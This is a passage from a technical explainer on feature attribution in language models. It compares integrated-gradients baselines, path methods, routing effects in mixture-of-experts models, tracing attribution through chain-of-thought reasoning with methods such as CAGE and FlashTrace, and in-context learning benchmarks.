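Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the **zero vector** because training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, so a vector of length zero represents the least important word possible. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object that this assumes a lot about the geometry of the embedding space. Their method instead learns the baseline vector, along with a small network that masks as many tokens as it can without changing the model's output. Each word is then compared with the vector that disturbs the predictions least, and that vector depends on the texts used to learn it.

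**Padding** may not be neutral, even though models normally ignore it, because an embedding that training has never adjusted can lie anywhere. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, warns that it may happen to lie close to a real word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect instead that training does change it. They also measured a model's output on inputs containing only mask tokens or only padding tokens. With 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for mask and 1.12 for padding. With a single token, it was 1.36 and 1.40, so whether a token passes the near-zero test can depend on the length of the text.

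The **mask token** comes from models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once and learn by filling in hidden words, so the mask is a familiar input for them. But this training also teaches them to predict the hidden word. If "Paris" is masked in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model can largely restore it, so "Paris" gets a low score. GPT-type models, which generate text from left to right, usually have no mask token.

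Every model that writes text has learned to treat an **end-of-sequence marker** as the end of a text. In the middle of a prompt, the marker signals that whatever follows belongs to a different text, so the model may fail to connect a question to the facts it refers to. An **average embedding** has no such specific meaning, but the average of thousands of word embeddings may not resemble that of a neutral word, or of any word.

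**Sampled replacements** keep the text readable, but they make the score depend on how predictable the original word was. If the model gave that word a probability of 95%, the original text makes up 95% of a probability-weighted average like the one Shilpika and colleagues use, so the score is close to zero even if the answer depends on that word.

**Attention masking** removes a token without replacing it. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking attention to the token in every layer. The other tokens keep their positions, whereas deletion moves every later token forward. But the remaining tokens receive more attention than before, because total attention is fixed.

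### Removal creates texts the model has never met

Changing pixels can produce an image unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experimental test that separates this effect from a fault in the model or the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead.

Removing a word from a text does different damage depending on the word. If "not" is removed from "The flight was not delayed", the result is an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, but if "flight" is removed, the result is ungrammatical. A removal method scores both words on the same scale, although the score for "not" measures a change of meaning and the score for "flight" includes the effect of broken grammar on the model. Shapley values make this worse because computing them requires the model's output for many texts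 in which most of the words are missing.

De Cao and colleagues describe a different problem they call hindsight bias. They trained a small network to detect whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s, and it was right more than 99% of the time. A search for the smallest part of the list that preserves the answer returns a single 8. One digit isn't enough to achieve that accuracy, so the network must have counted the others too. We can remove the other digits only because we already know the answer.

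### The straight line between two embeddings

IG also needs gradients at the points between the baseline and the real input. An embedding that is 60% "good" and 40% padding is not the embedding of any word, but the network processes it anyway, and its gradient there goes into the score. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measure the problem as the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest real word:

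$$\mathrm{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\min_{v \in V}\mathrm{dist}(w^k, v).$$

Here $w^k$ is the $k$-th of $m$ points on the path for word $w$, and $V$ is the set of all word embeddings.

**Discretized IG** bends the path towards real words. Starting at the input word, it searches the nearest neighbours for a suitable anchor and adjusts that anchor so that every component lies between the input word's value and the baseline's. It then repeats the search from the anchor.

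Suppose embeddings have only two components, the word is at $(4,2)$, the baseline is at $(0,0)$, and the path has four steps. The first point on the straight line is $(3, 1.5)$. A neighbouring word at $(2.5, 2.2)$ has an acceptable first component, but its second is above the word's 2, so the method resets that component to 1.5, its value on the straight line. The path then goes through $(2.5, 1.5)$, which still isn't a word's embedding but is 0.70 from the neighbour, compared with 0.86 for the point on the straight line. In Sanyal and Ren's tests with BERT on short film reviews, the average distance fell from 0.302 to 0.173.

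Sinha Roy and Kundu point out that a path from neighbour to neighbour can stray far from both ends, with its points unevenly spaced. To correct this, their method, **Uniform Discretized IG**, first marks evenly spaced points on the straight line between the ends and then chooses a word near each one. For BERT on long film reviews, the median completeness error was 15%, compared with 110% for Discretized IG.

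**Sequential IG** deals with the sentence instead of the word. Ordinary IG fades all the words together, and Enguehard argues that a half-faded sentence may mean something quite different from the original. His method moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding, while the other words keep their real values. Completeness then holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

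where $j$ runs over the components of the embedding and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ masked.

The right-hand side is the removal score. Apart from numerical error and a final rescaling, Sequential IG gives each word the score we would get by masking it and running the model again, but takes much more computation. It also shares a weakness of removal scores, which can add up to more than the output. In the product example with a baseline of zero, each factor scores 6, for a total of 12, while the output is only 6.

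### What happened on classifiers

Researchers tested all three variants mainly on BERT-type models that label film reviews as positive or negative. In 2021, Sanyal and Ren used padding as the baseline, and Discretized IG, which follows a different path from ordinary IG, beat ordinary IG and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings. Changing the baseline to the mask token reversed this result in Enguehard's 2023 comparison, where ordinary IG beat Discretized IG on 26 of 27 measurements.

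Sequential IG did best in most of Enguehard's comparisons. The tests hide the words with the highest scores and measure the change in the prediction, so a method that measures the effect of hiding each word has an advantage. Uniform Discretized IG then beat both IG and Discretized IG on almost every measure. But Sinha Roy and Kundu's figures for ordinary IG on the short reviews are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding, while the new method used the mask, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the path rather than the mask.

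Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted artificial tokens that determined the label, trained BERT until it followed this rule almost perfectly, and counted how many of the inserted tokens the attribution method ranked highest. The table gives the results for IG on the logit.

| Planted rule | Zero vector | Mask | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
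| One token, short reviews | 29% | 71% | 79% |
| Two tokens in a set order, short reviews | 31% | 71% | 14% |
| One token, long reviews | 59% | 99% | 28% |

Padding was the best baseline for one rule and the worst for another. The plain gradient norm, which uses no baseline, found at least 87% of the planted tokens in every BERT experiment. These models read the whole text at once and choose between two labels, so we can't infer from their results which baseline suits a model that generates text. But the results do show that a poor baseline can hide a token that decides the outcome.

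### Baselines in models that write text

Ye and colleagues compared two baselines, the zero vector and padding, on Gemma-2-2B, a small generative model. They used six tasks that mostly required the model to infer a rule from examples. In all six, IG identified the crucial example more often with the zero vector than with padding. This result helps in choosing between the two baselines, but it doesn't show that the model processes a zero vector as a missing word.

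They also suggest why IG struggles with prompts like these. For a single word such as "excellent", the path from zero might pass near "decent" and "good", which is at least a meaningful direction. But a prompt full of examples defines a task, and when all the examples are scaled halfway to zero, the prompt may define a different task or none. The gradients there no longer describe how the model solves the original task.

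*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difficulty comes from training. An autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the ones before it, learns from intact text, so it never learns to represent the absence of information. Its output for a zero vector or a padding token is therefore extrapolation.

A masked-diffusion model learns by repairing damaged text. Training picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, and penalises the model for wrong guesses at the set $M$ of hidden positions:

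$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x^i \mid x_t)\right].$$

Here $x^i$ is the original token at position $i$, and $x_t$ is the damaged text. Since $t$ varies, training includes texts with a few gaps and texts that are almost all gaps. For such a model, the mask token is a familiar input that means "no information at this position".

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs and built a model of this type, Steerling-8B, so their argument favours their own product. Their claim about training is easy to verify from the two objectives. Whether a trained mask leads to more faithful scores is an empirical question. A good test would be to plant known tokens in the training text of two otherwise similar models, one autoregressive and one masked-diffusion.

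The closest evidence from outside the company is the work on BERT, which also has a trained mask. Enguehard found that IG improved greatly when the mask replaced padding, and in the planted-token tests the mask usually beat the alternatives. Bastings and colleagues also tried several replacements with LIME, and a token for unknown words nearly always worked better than the mask. They suggest this is because the later training on film reviews had used the unknown-word token but not the mask. If so, a model that has learned to treat the mask as missing text can partly lose that ability when further training leaves the mask out.

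The argument also supports masking whole tokens better than it supports integrated gradients (IG). Training covers the mask and the real token but not the blends between them that IG uses, such as an embedding that is 40% mask and 60% "Paris". Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the path from the mask to the real token as made up of states the model met in training.

An already trained autoregressive model can still learn to handle missing tokens. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that taught models to do this by adding masked inputs during fine-tuning. The attribution scores then explain the fine-tuned model, which may behave differently from the original.

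### When the path switches parts of the network on and off

IG relies on the output changing smoothly between the baseline and the input, which mixture-of-experts models don't guarantee. In each expert layer, a router scores the sub-networks, or experts, for a token, keeps the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs using weights based on those scores. As an embedding moves along the path, the weights change gradually, but at certain points one expert replaces another and the output can jump. The gradient measures the slope on either side of the jump, so it doesn't capture the jump itself.

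Suppose a router uses expert A, with output $x$, when $x$ is below 0.5, and expert B, with output $x + 1$, otherwise. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ the output rises from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on both sides of the switch, so IG gives 1 and misses half the change. Using more integration steps doesn't help. If we use expert B for the whole path, the output rises from 1 to 2, and IG's result of 1 is correct.

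Nguyen ran this comparison on OLMoE-1B-7B with 60 questions. In one version, the router chose experts again at every step of the path. In the other, Nguyen fixed the experts the router had chosen for the real input and let only their weights vary. The completeness error is the gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in output, as a percentage of that change, so it can exceed 100% when the scores overshoot.

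More steps should shrink the error, but with routing recomputed, the median error was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. With routing frozen, the error fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Freezing the routing gave the lower error on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200.

Expert switching is therefore a major source of the error in this model, but apparently not the only one. Nguyen's code gave almost exact results on a linear model, so a programming mistake is unlikely. The experiments used a number format with only two to three significant digits, so rounding may account for some of the remaining 17%. Short trials on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral-8x7B, also produced large, irregular errors. Freezing changed these errors substantially but did not make them consistently small.

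For comparison, Nguyen tested Steerling-8B, which has no such switching along the path. The base model's error fell from 97% with one step to 18% with 256 steps. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also doesn't test the trained mask, because Nguyen's set-up specifies an all-zero baseline.

Freezing also leaves out any effect a word has by changing which experts process the text. In the toy example, the frozen version explains the rise from 1 to 2 but not the effect of switching from A to B. Removal methods include this effect because they compare the outputs of two complete runs.

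A ranking can be useful even when its completeness error is large. Nguyen's rankings beat random orderings for 91% of the output tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. That is a low bar, but how well a ranking did was only weakly related to its completeness error, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.22. Similarly, in Enguehard's results on BERT, going from 50 to 250 steps cut the gap in IG's total from 0.30 to 0.06 but hardly changed the test results. Completeness is necessary for claiming that a paragraph contributed 60% of a log-probability, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful ranking.

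### Averaging, or choosing a contrast

If no single baseline is right, the scores can be averaged over many, but someone still has to choose which baselines to include and how often. In the product example, the average over the three baselines is 1.5 for $x_1$ and 4.5 for $x_2$, the same scores that the baseline $(1,0)$ gives by itself.

Averages can also cancel. From $(4,0)$, $x_1$ moves down to its real value, and its score is

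$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = -2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = -3.$$

The average of this and the +3 from $(0,0)$ is zero, although $x_1$ matters in both comparisons. The same could happen with a price of $200 in a prompt about whether to buy something. Comparisons with cheaper and more expensive alternatives would give the price scores of opposite sign, and their average might make it look as if the model ignored the price. Anyone who averages should also report the spread. The average is most useful when the question is about a population, such as how one job application compares with a typical one.

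The other reply is to choose a baseline that fits the question instead of looking for a neutral one. For the summary that dates a merger "in April" when the document only says "spring", the developer can replace "spring" with "autumn", leave everything else alone, and measure how far the log-probability of "in April" falls. Both documents are ordinary English, and the result measures the effect of "spring" as opposed to "autumn".

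When the baseline is a deliberate contrast, its output no longer has to be near zero. If we want to know how much it mattered that $x_1$ was 2 rather than 1, the right baseline is $(1, 3)$, where the output is 3. IG then gives $x_1$ a score of 3 and $x_2$ a score of 0, which add up to the change in output from 3 to 6.

I think this is the stronger reply, but its answers are narrow.

Replacing "spring" with "April" would probably not lower the log-probability, so "spring" would seem not to matter. IG gives a score of zero to words that both versions share, such as "merger", however much the model relies on them. An analyst could also pick the contrast that gives the desired result. For example, the baselines between $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ all have an output of zero, but $x_1$ can get any score from 3 down to 0 depending on which one the analyst picks. A score is therefore of little use to anyone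 else unless the analyst also reports the baseline and the reason for choosing it.

IG also needs both prompts to have the same number of tokens, and its line from "autumn" to "spring" still passes through embeddings that belong to no word. For a single swap, running the model once with each word takes less compute and avoids both problems.

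## What happens to the scores when a model reasons in writing before it answers?

Suppose the model that misdated the merger had first written: "The document expects the merger in spring, so April is a reasonable date." If we again replaced "spring" with "autumn" in the document but left the reasoning unchanged, the log-probability of "in April" would hardly change, because the reasoning still contains "April". The word "spring" therefore scores close to zero, although the model would probably have reasoned differently without it.

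### Why the latest reasoning gets the credit

By the time a model answers, its reasoning has often stated the result, so the prompt has little direct effect on the answer. In an invented example, if the reasoning ends with "so the total is 12", the model might give "12" a probability of 0.99 with the full prompt and 0.97 without it, a difference of 0.02 in log-probability. Without any reasoning, the same two probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.05, a difference of 2.5. Any method that measures direct effects will have the same problem.

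Studies of real models show the same pattern. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) examines three small models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning, but more to each other. Yuan and colleagues measured direct scores in a model that answers questions about images. On average, 22% of a generated token's credit went to the token just before it and 58% to the previous 20 tokens. The image received 0.7% of the answer's credit.

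### The evidence that reasoning absorbs attribution

Pan and colleagues call this effect absorption. They tested it on a task in which variable assignments such as "X2 = X1" are scattered through unrelated text and the model must follow the chain. Qwen-3 8B, an open-weight language model, answered correctly both times, once directly and once after reasoning in writing. Pan and colleagues then used AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation for transformers, to attribute each answer to the text before it.

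| | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution on the input | 19% | 7% |
| Recovery rate | 26% | 9% |

The drop in recovery rate matters more because it means that the order of the input tokens changed too. Recovery rate depends only on how the input tokens rank against each other, and that ranking would have stayed the same if the reasoning had just taken an equal proportion of every input token's score.

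The evidence is thin because the comparison uses only one example. Pan and colleagues also write in their appendix that the recovery figures come from a perturbation method, which contradicts the main text. The experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it usually is.

### An example with one reasoning token

An answer depends on two prompt tokens, P1 and P2, and on one reasoning token, R, which depends on P1 and P2. The weights are invented, and each row adds up to one.

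| | P1 | P2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| R depends on | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| The answer depends on | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The direct scores of P1 and P2 are equal, at 0.05. To include their influence through R, we multiply the weights along each path and add the results:

$$\text{P1}: 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.77, \qquad \text{P2}: 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.23.$$

P1 matters over three times as much as P2 because R depends mostly on P1. Treating the tie as a finding about the prompt would be the self-attribution fallacy.

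Dropping R and rescaling the other scores doesn't help, since it turns 0.05 and 0.05 into 0.5 and 0.5. The direct scores can also put the tokens in the wrong order. P2 would rank first if the direct scores were 0.04 for P1 and 0.06 for P2, but the traced scores would be 0.76 for P1 and 0.24 for P2.

### CAGE: tracing through a token influence graph

Walker and Ewetz extend this calculation to a whole response with CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which works with any attribution method that can explain a single generated token.

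CAGE first attributes every generated token to all the tokens before it, including those the model generated. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each row of scores by its sum, so that the influences on each generated token add up to one. The result is a token influence graph, which CAGE stores as a matrix $A$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the direct influence of token $j$ on token $i$. With the tokens in the order P1, P2, R, answer, the example becomes

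$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two rows are empty because the model did not generate the prompt.

Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the influence along paths of two steps. The bottom row of $A^2$ is $(0.72, 0.18, 0, 0)$, the influence of P1 and P2 through R. The matrix $A^3$ would cover paths of three steps, but here it is zero because no path is that long. CAGE adds up all the powers:

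$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum always ends, because influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones. The bottom row of $Y$ is $(0.77, 0.23, 0.9, 0)$, and its first two entries are the traced scores. For an answer of several tokens, CAGE adds up their rows.

We can also think of $Y$ as describing a random walk. The walk starts at an answer token and repeatedly steps back to an earlier token, choosing each one with a probability equal to its weight. The traced score of a prompt token is the probability that the walk ends at that token. The walk has to end somewhere in the prompt, so the prompt scores for one answer token add up to one.

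Building the graph takes most of the compute. With a 20-step version of integrated gradients (IG), a response of 1,000 tokens needs 20,000 forward and backward passes. Walker and Ewetz therefore work with sentences, either averaging token scores over pairs of sentences or, with perturbation methods, removing whole sentences. Once the graph exists, explaining another part of the response takes very little compute.

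### FlashTrace: explaining many tokens at once

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, treats a group of tokens as one target, which reduces computation enough to make tracing practical for long responses. It builds on Information Flow Routes (IFR), which scores a contribution by how much a vector would shrink without it.

Inside an attention head, source token $j$ sends the same vector $v_j$ to every later token, scaled by the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ that token $i$ gives it. Its contribution to a whole span $S$ is therefore

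$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}.$$

If two answer tokens attend to a source token with weights of 0.2 and 0.3, FlashTrace can add the weights and scale the source's vector once by 0.5. It then compares this contribution with the sum of the target tokens' vectors. For a span of $M$ tokens, vectors of length $D$ and a text of $N$ tokens, the work per layer falls from about $MND$ operations to $N(M + D)$, which is roughly 800 times fewer when $M = 1{,}000$ and $D = 4{,}096$.

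Tracing then takes place in hops. Hop 0 attributes the answer to everything before it. Hop 1 takes the reasoning tokens as its target and weights each by its score from hop 0, so reasoning that mattered for the answer counts most. Further hops repeat the procedure with the new scores. If $\rho_k$ is the share of attribution that lands on reasoning tokens in hop $k$, and $w_I^{(k)}$ holds the scores on the input, the final scores are

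$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_I^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w_I^{(2)} + \dots$$

In the example, hop 0 gives each prompt token 0.05 and leaves $\rho_0 = 0.9$ on R. Hop 1 gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the final scores are again 0.77 and 0.23.

FlashTrace and CAGE can give different results on longer chains because FlashTrace normally stops after one hop. Suppose every hop leaves 90% of the attribution on reasoning tokens. Hop 0 then assigns 10% to the prompt and hop 1 another 9%, while the remaining 81% never reaches the prompt.

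FlashTrace is much faster than competing methods on long responses. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it took less than 20 seconds, while IFR took more than 38 minutes. This speed comes with some loss of accuracy. When Pan and colleagues traced every reasoning token separately on multi-step questions, the runtime rose from 0.72 to 11.2 seconds, but the RISE deletion score improved from 0.128 to 0.116. FlashTrace also needs the attention weights of every layer. In one test, recomputing them instead of storing them cut peak memory by 62% but took 42% longer.

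### How much does CAGE help?

Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and attributed the model's final sentence to the problem. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was within 50% of the average for relevant sentences. The table compares coverage for direct prompt scores and CAGE.

| Base method | Model | Direct | CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
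| Perturbation | Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.437 |
| Perturbation | Qwen 3 8B | 0.230 | 0.425 |
| IG | Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| IG | Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| IG | Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 |

CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, but with IG it did not improve results on either 8B model. Tracing multiplies the base method's scores, so it also multiplies their errors, which may be why it doesn't help when those scores are poor. The coverage measure assumes that every relevant sentence matters about equally, so a method that spreads credit evenly will do well even if the model relied mostly on one sentence.

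The deletion results are more consistent. CAGE scored better in all 120 comparisons, which covered four models, three datasets, five base methods, and both RISE and MAS. The size of the gain depends on the base method. For Qwen 3 8B on MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, CAGE lowered RISE from 0.305 to 0.230 with perturbation. With IG on the arithmetic problems, it lowered RISE only from 0.204 to 0.196.

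### How much does FlashTrace help?

The next table compares FlashTrace with IFR in Pan and colleagues' tests on Qwen-3 8B. Higher recovery is better, and lower RISE is better.

| Task | Recovery, IFR | Recovery, FlashTrace | RISE, IFR | RISE, FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find two values under one key | 57.5% | 55.6% | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Find values for two keys | 47.1% | 48.3% | 0.075 | 0.068 |
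| Follow a variable over four steps | 25.3% | 75.5% | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine facts | 26.8% | 38.4% | 0.074 | 0.033 |
| MoreHopQA | | | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| MATH, competition problems | | | 0.354 | 0.348 |

The two methods perform similarly on simple retrieval, as expected, since it involves little reasoning to trace. IFR has the better MAS score on four of the six retrieval tasks. The variable-tracking result is harder to interpret because FlashTrace found three times as many of the relevant tokens but did slightly worse in the deletion test. Removing one link may be enough to break the chain, and finding the others would then improve a method's result in this test only a little.

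Liang and colleagues later reran the methods on the examples Pan and colleagues had released, and FlashTrace's large lead disappeared. On the four variable-tracking tasks, IFR recovered 79.4% of the evidence on average, AttnLRP 79.0% and FlashTrace 76.6%, even with three hops. Some of these tasks allowed more tokens than the original 10%, but that can't fully explain the change, because IFR also rose from 25% to 70% on the four-step task, where the limit was still 10%.

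Liang and colleagues ranked only tokens in the passage itself. Instructions or other text outside the passage may originally have taken some of the places in IFR's top 10%. Either way, two methods that do no tracing found most of the evidence even though the model had reasoned first. Reasoning tokens can therefore receive most of the attribution without ruining the ranking of the remaining tokens.

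Pan and colleagues' results also raise doubts about the benefit of extra hops. On MoreHopQA, RISE was 0.127 with no tracing hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. MAS improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one hop, then returned to 0.209 with three. They write that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness, but these figures don't support that. FlashTrace already beat IFR on this dataset without tracing hops, so its advantage probably comes from treating the answer as one span.

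### Longer paths in a model that reads images

The best evidence for tracing comes from Yuan and colleagues. Their method, VTRACE, sums all paths with the same matrix series as CAGE. In one example, a question depended on a police officer's cap, and the model's reasoning included words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct scores ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and summing all paths raised it to 2nd.

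The answer's image share rose from 0.7% to 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight steps and 8.5% with paths of any length. The continued increase suggests that tracing only one or two steps can miss much of the image's share. When Yuan and colleagues removed tracing from their method, the deletion score worsened from 0.187 to 0.273. Summing paths also improved IFR, most clearly when each extra step counted half as much as the one before.

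These results don't necessarily contradict the flat results for FlashTrace. Each of an image's many patches contributes a little to many reasoning tokens, so evidence can travel along many weak paths, while a planted sentence in a text may need only one strong path.

### Explaining the whole response avoids part of the problem

Another option is to make the reasoning part of the target. Given the prompt $x$, the log-probability of the reasoning $r$ and the answer $y$ together is

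$$\log p(r, y \mid x) = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(y \mid x, r).$$

A prompt token that shaped the reasoning gets credit through the first term, so the reasoning no longer competes with the prompt for credit. DeltaTrace uses this target in most of its tests. On MATH, its RISE score was 0.232, and FlashTrace's was 0.349. DeltaTrace did worse than FlashTrace on all three tasks that required the values of several keys.

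The drawback is that every part of the reasoning counts, whether or not the answer used it. If a model spends 300 tokens on an approach and then abandons it, the prompt words that suggested the approach still get credit. Tracing back from the answer should give them little credit. The deletion test can't detect this difference because it also measures the probability of the whole response. The test therefore favours DeltaTrace, which explains that same quantity.

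### Influence against the answer disappears

CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE all discard negative contributions. A prompt token that made the answer less likely gets no negative score, so a user can't tell it apart from a token that had no effect. Discarding negative contributions also loses some support for the answer. Suppose a prompt token lowers the probability of an objection in the reasoning, with a weight of −0.5, and the objection lowers the probability of the answer, with a weight of −0.4. The token then supports the answer through the objection, with a weight of $-0.5 \times -0.4 = 0.2$. Setting both negative weights to zero removes this support.

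Walker and Ewetz argue that negative values make the calculation unstable, because signs flip along the paths and totals cancel or grow very large. They tested this on Qwen 3 8B, using perturbation scores on 100 MoreHopQA examples.

| Version of CAGE | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives removed, rows add up to one | 0.186 | 0.250 |
| Negatives removed, rows not rescaled | 0.212 | 0.325 |
| Negatives kept, rows not rescaled | 0.214 | 0.332 |

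Dropping the rescaling caused most of the damage, and keeping the negative values made little further difference. The missing test would keep the signs but divide each row by the sum of its absolute values, so that the numbers can't grow without limit. Walker and Ewetz leave signed graphs to future work. DeltaTrace keeps the signs, but it explains the response as a whole and doesn't show which reasoning token passed on an influence.

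### Influence doesn't always multiply along a path

The traced score in the P1/P2 example assumes that 90% of whatever shaped R also reaches the answer. Suppose a prompt says that Ana owes 12 dollars, and the model writes "Ana owes 12 dollars" before answering the question "How much?" The reasoning sentence depends equally on "Ana" and "12", and the answer depends entirely on that sentence. Sentence-level tracing therefore gives "Ana" and "12" a score of 0.5 each, even though the answer would still be 12 dollars if we changed the name to Ben everywhere.

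Tracing individual tokens helps here because the answer can depend on the reasoning token "12" and not on "Ana". It is only a partial solution because a single token's vector can carry several pieces of information. FlashTrace also adds the vectors of many tokens together, so opposing contributions could cancel. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen but did not find that it harmed their results.

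Rescaling each row can also mislead. If the model writes the total twice, a perturbation method may find only a weak influence from either copy, and CAGE scales such influences up until they sum to one. A token that nothing influenced much then looks the same as one with a single decisive source.

Walker and Ewetz don't claim that their graph describes the model's internal computation. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim about FlowTracer, which traces attention from the answer back to the prompt. The paper presents attention as a useful graph of interactions between tokens, not as a full explanation of reasoning.

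### The trace is only one of many

All these methods take the written reasoning as given. A model that samples its tokens could have reasoned in other ways, and the probability of its answer covers all of them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r).$$

A traced map explains one $r$. If a model solves an equation by algebra in one run and by trial and error in the next, the two maps can differ even though the prompt and the answer are the same. Explaining a single $r$ is reasonable if the user wants to understand one response. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) deliberately limits its method to one given trace.

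Like any score for a fixed response, the map doesn't show what the model would write if the prompt were different. Suppose the question is whether three boxes of four pens contain more than ten pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and answers "yes". The "yes" depends on "12", and "12" depends on "three", so "three" gets a high traced score. With five boxes, however, the model would write "5 × 4 = 20" and still answer "yes". The score shows that "three" made the original reasoning more likely, but changing it may not change the answer. To find out, we have to let the model write again, either from a changed prompt or after we intervene on a whole reasoning step.

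### What happens at each step is still missing

Even a perfect map of which tokens influenced which would not show the calculation inside the network that got the model from one step to the next. In "3 × 4 = 12", the map connects "12" to "3" and "4". It could look the same if the model had added the two numbers and written "7", or if it had reused a memorized result from a similar problem.

Yuan and colleagues found that VTRACE did about as well on wrong answers as on right ones, with deletion scores of 0.176 and 0.171, so a faithful map doesn't show that the reasoning was correct. When an answer is wrong, the map can show a developer what material the model used, but the developer still has to check each step for the mistake.

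Tracing works less well when the model leaves steps unwritten. Yuan and colleagues report that VTRACE can miss important parts of an image if the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect them. If a model reads a contract and writes only "Clause 7 applies, so the claim fails", the map may connect that sentence to clause 7 and to the claim, but it won't show how the model determined that the clause applied.

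## Can attribution find the example from which a model inferred a rule?

A language model can often infer a rule from a few worked examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The prompt never states the rule, so an attribution method has no single phrase to highlight. But a researcher can write the examples so that only one of them identifies the rule, then check whether the attribution method gives that example the highest score. Ye and colleagues built a set of tasks this way.

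### One example that settles the rule

In their Add-or-Multiply task, the model sees strings of letters and has to continue the pattern.

| Prompt | If the rule is "add two letters" | If the rule is "double the letters" |
|---|---|---|
| aa → aaaa | Fits | Fits |
| hh → hhhh | Fits | Fits |
| vvv → vvvvv | Fits | Does not fit |
| i → ? | iii | ii |

The first two examples fit both rules, because two plus two equals two times two. The third rules out doubling, so the answer is "iii". In other versions of the task, the third example is "vvv → vvvvvv", and the answer is "ii".

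Four more tasks have the same design. In Linear-or-Distinct, for example, "a a b a → b" could mean "copy the third letter" or "copy the odd one out". In Verb-Object, a label of True could depend on the verb ("like" or "love") or on the object (a city or an animal). A sixth task, associative recall, only requires the model to look up the value that the prompt pairs with a key.

Ye and colleagues wrote 360 questions per task. Each of the two rules was correct in half of them, and the decisive example could appear anywhere except first. They tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, using prompts of 10, 50 or 100 examples. They fine-tuned the models on each task and then discarded wrong answers, so a poor result can't be due to a model failing to solve the puzzle.

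An example's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions in which the decisive example scores highest. Top-2 accuracy also counts questions in which it scores second highest, since the model has to compare the decisive example with at least one other. With ten examples, random guessing would give a top-1 accuracy of 10% and a top-2 accuracy of 20%.

### Simple methods did better than integrated gradients

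Removal did best overall, as expected, because the tasks are designed so that nobody could work out the answer without the decisive example. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually beat gradient × input, and integrated gradients (IG) came last in all six tasks. The comparison is a little unfair to IG, because it explained only the right answer's probability, while the other methods explained the difference in probability between the right answer and the answer under the rival rule. IG also had to use a zero baseline, which may not represent missing examples well.

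No method did well on Verb-Object or on two other tasks about the form of a sentence. A control that did not use the model, and picked the example whose spelling was closest to the question, was fairly competitive, although the gradient norm often beat it.

Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Ye and colleagues don't explain why, and their largest model is small by current standards, so it's unclear how far the trend continues. On Gemma-2-2B, the only model for which they report this comparison, the gradient methods kept or improved their accuracy when the prompt grew from 10 to 100 examples, even though the chance of guessing the decisive example at random fell from 10% to 1%.

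### When removing the decisive example changes nothing

Removal should have found the decisive example almost every time on these tasks, but on most of them it did so only a little over half the time. To find out why, Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example and checked which rule Gemma-2-2B then followed.

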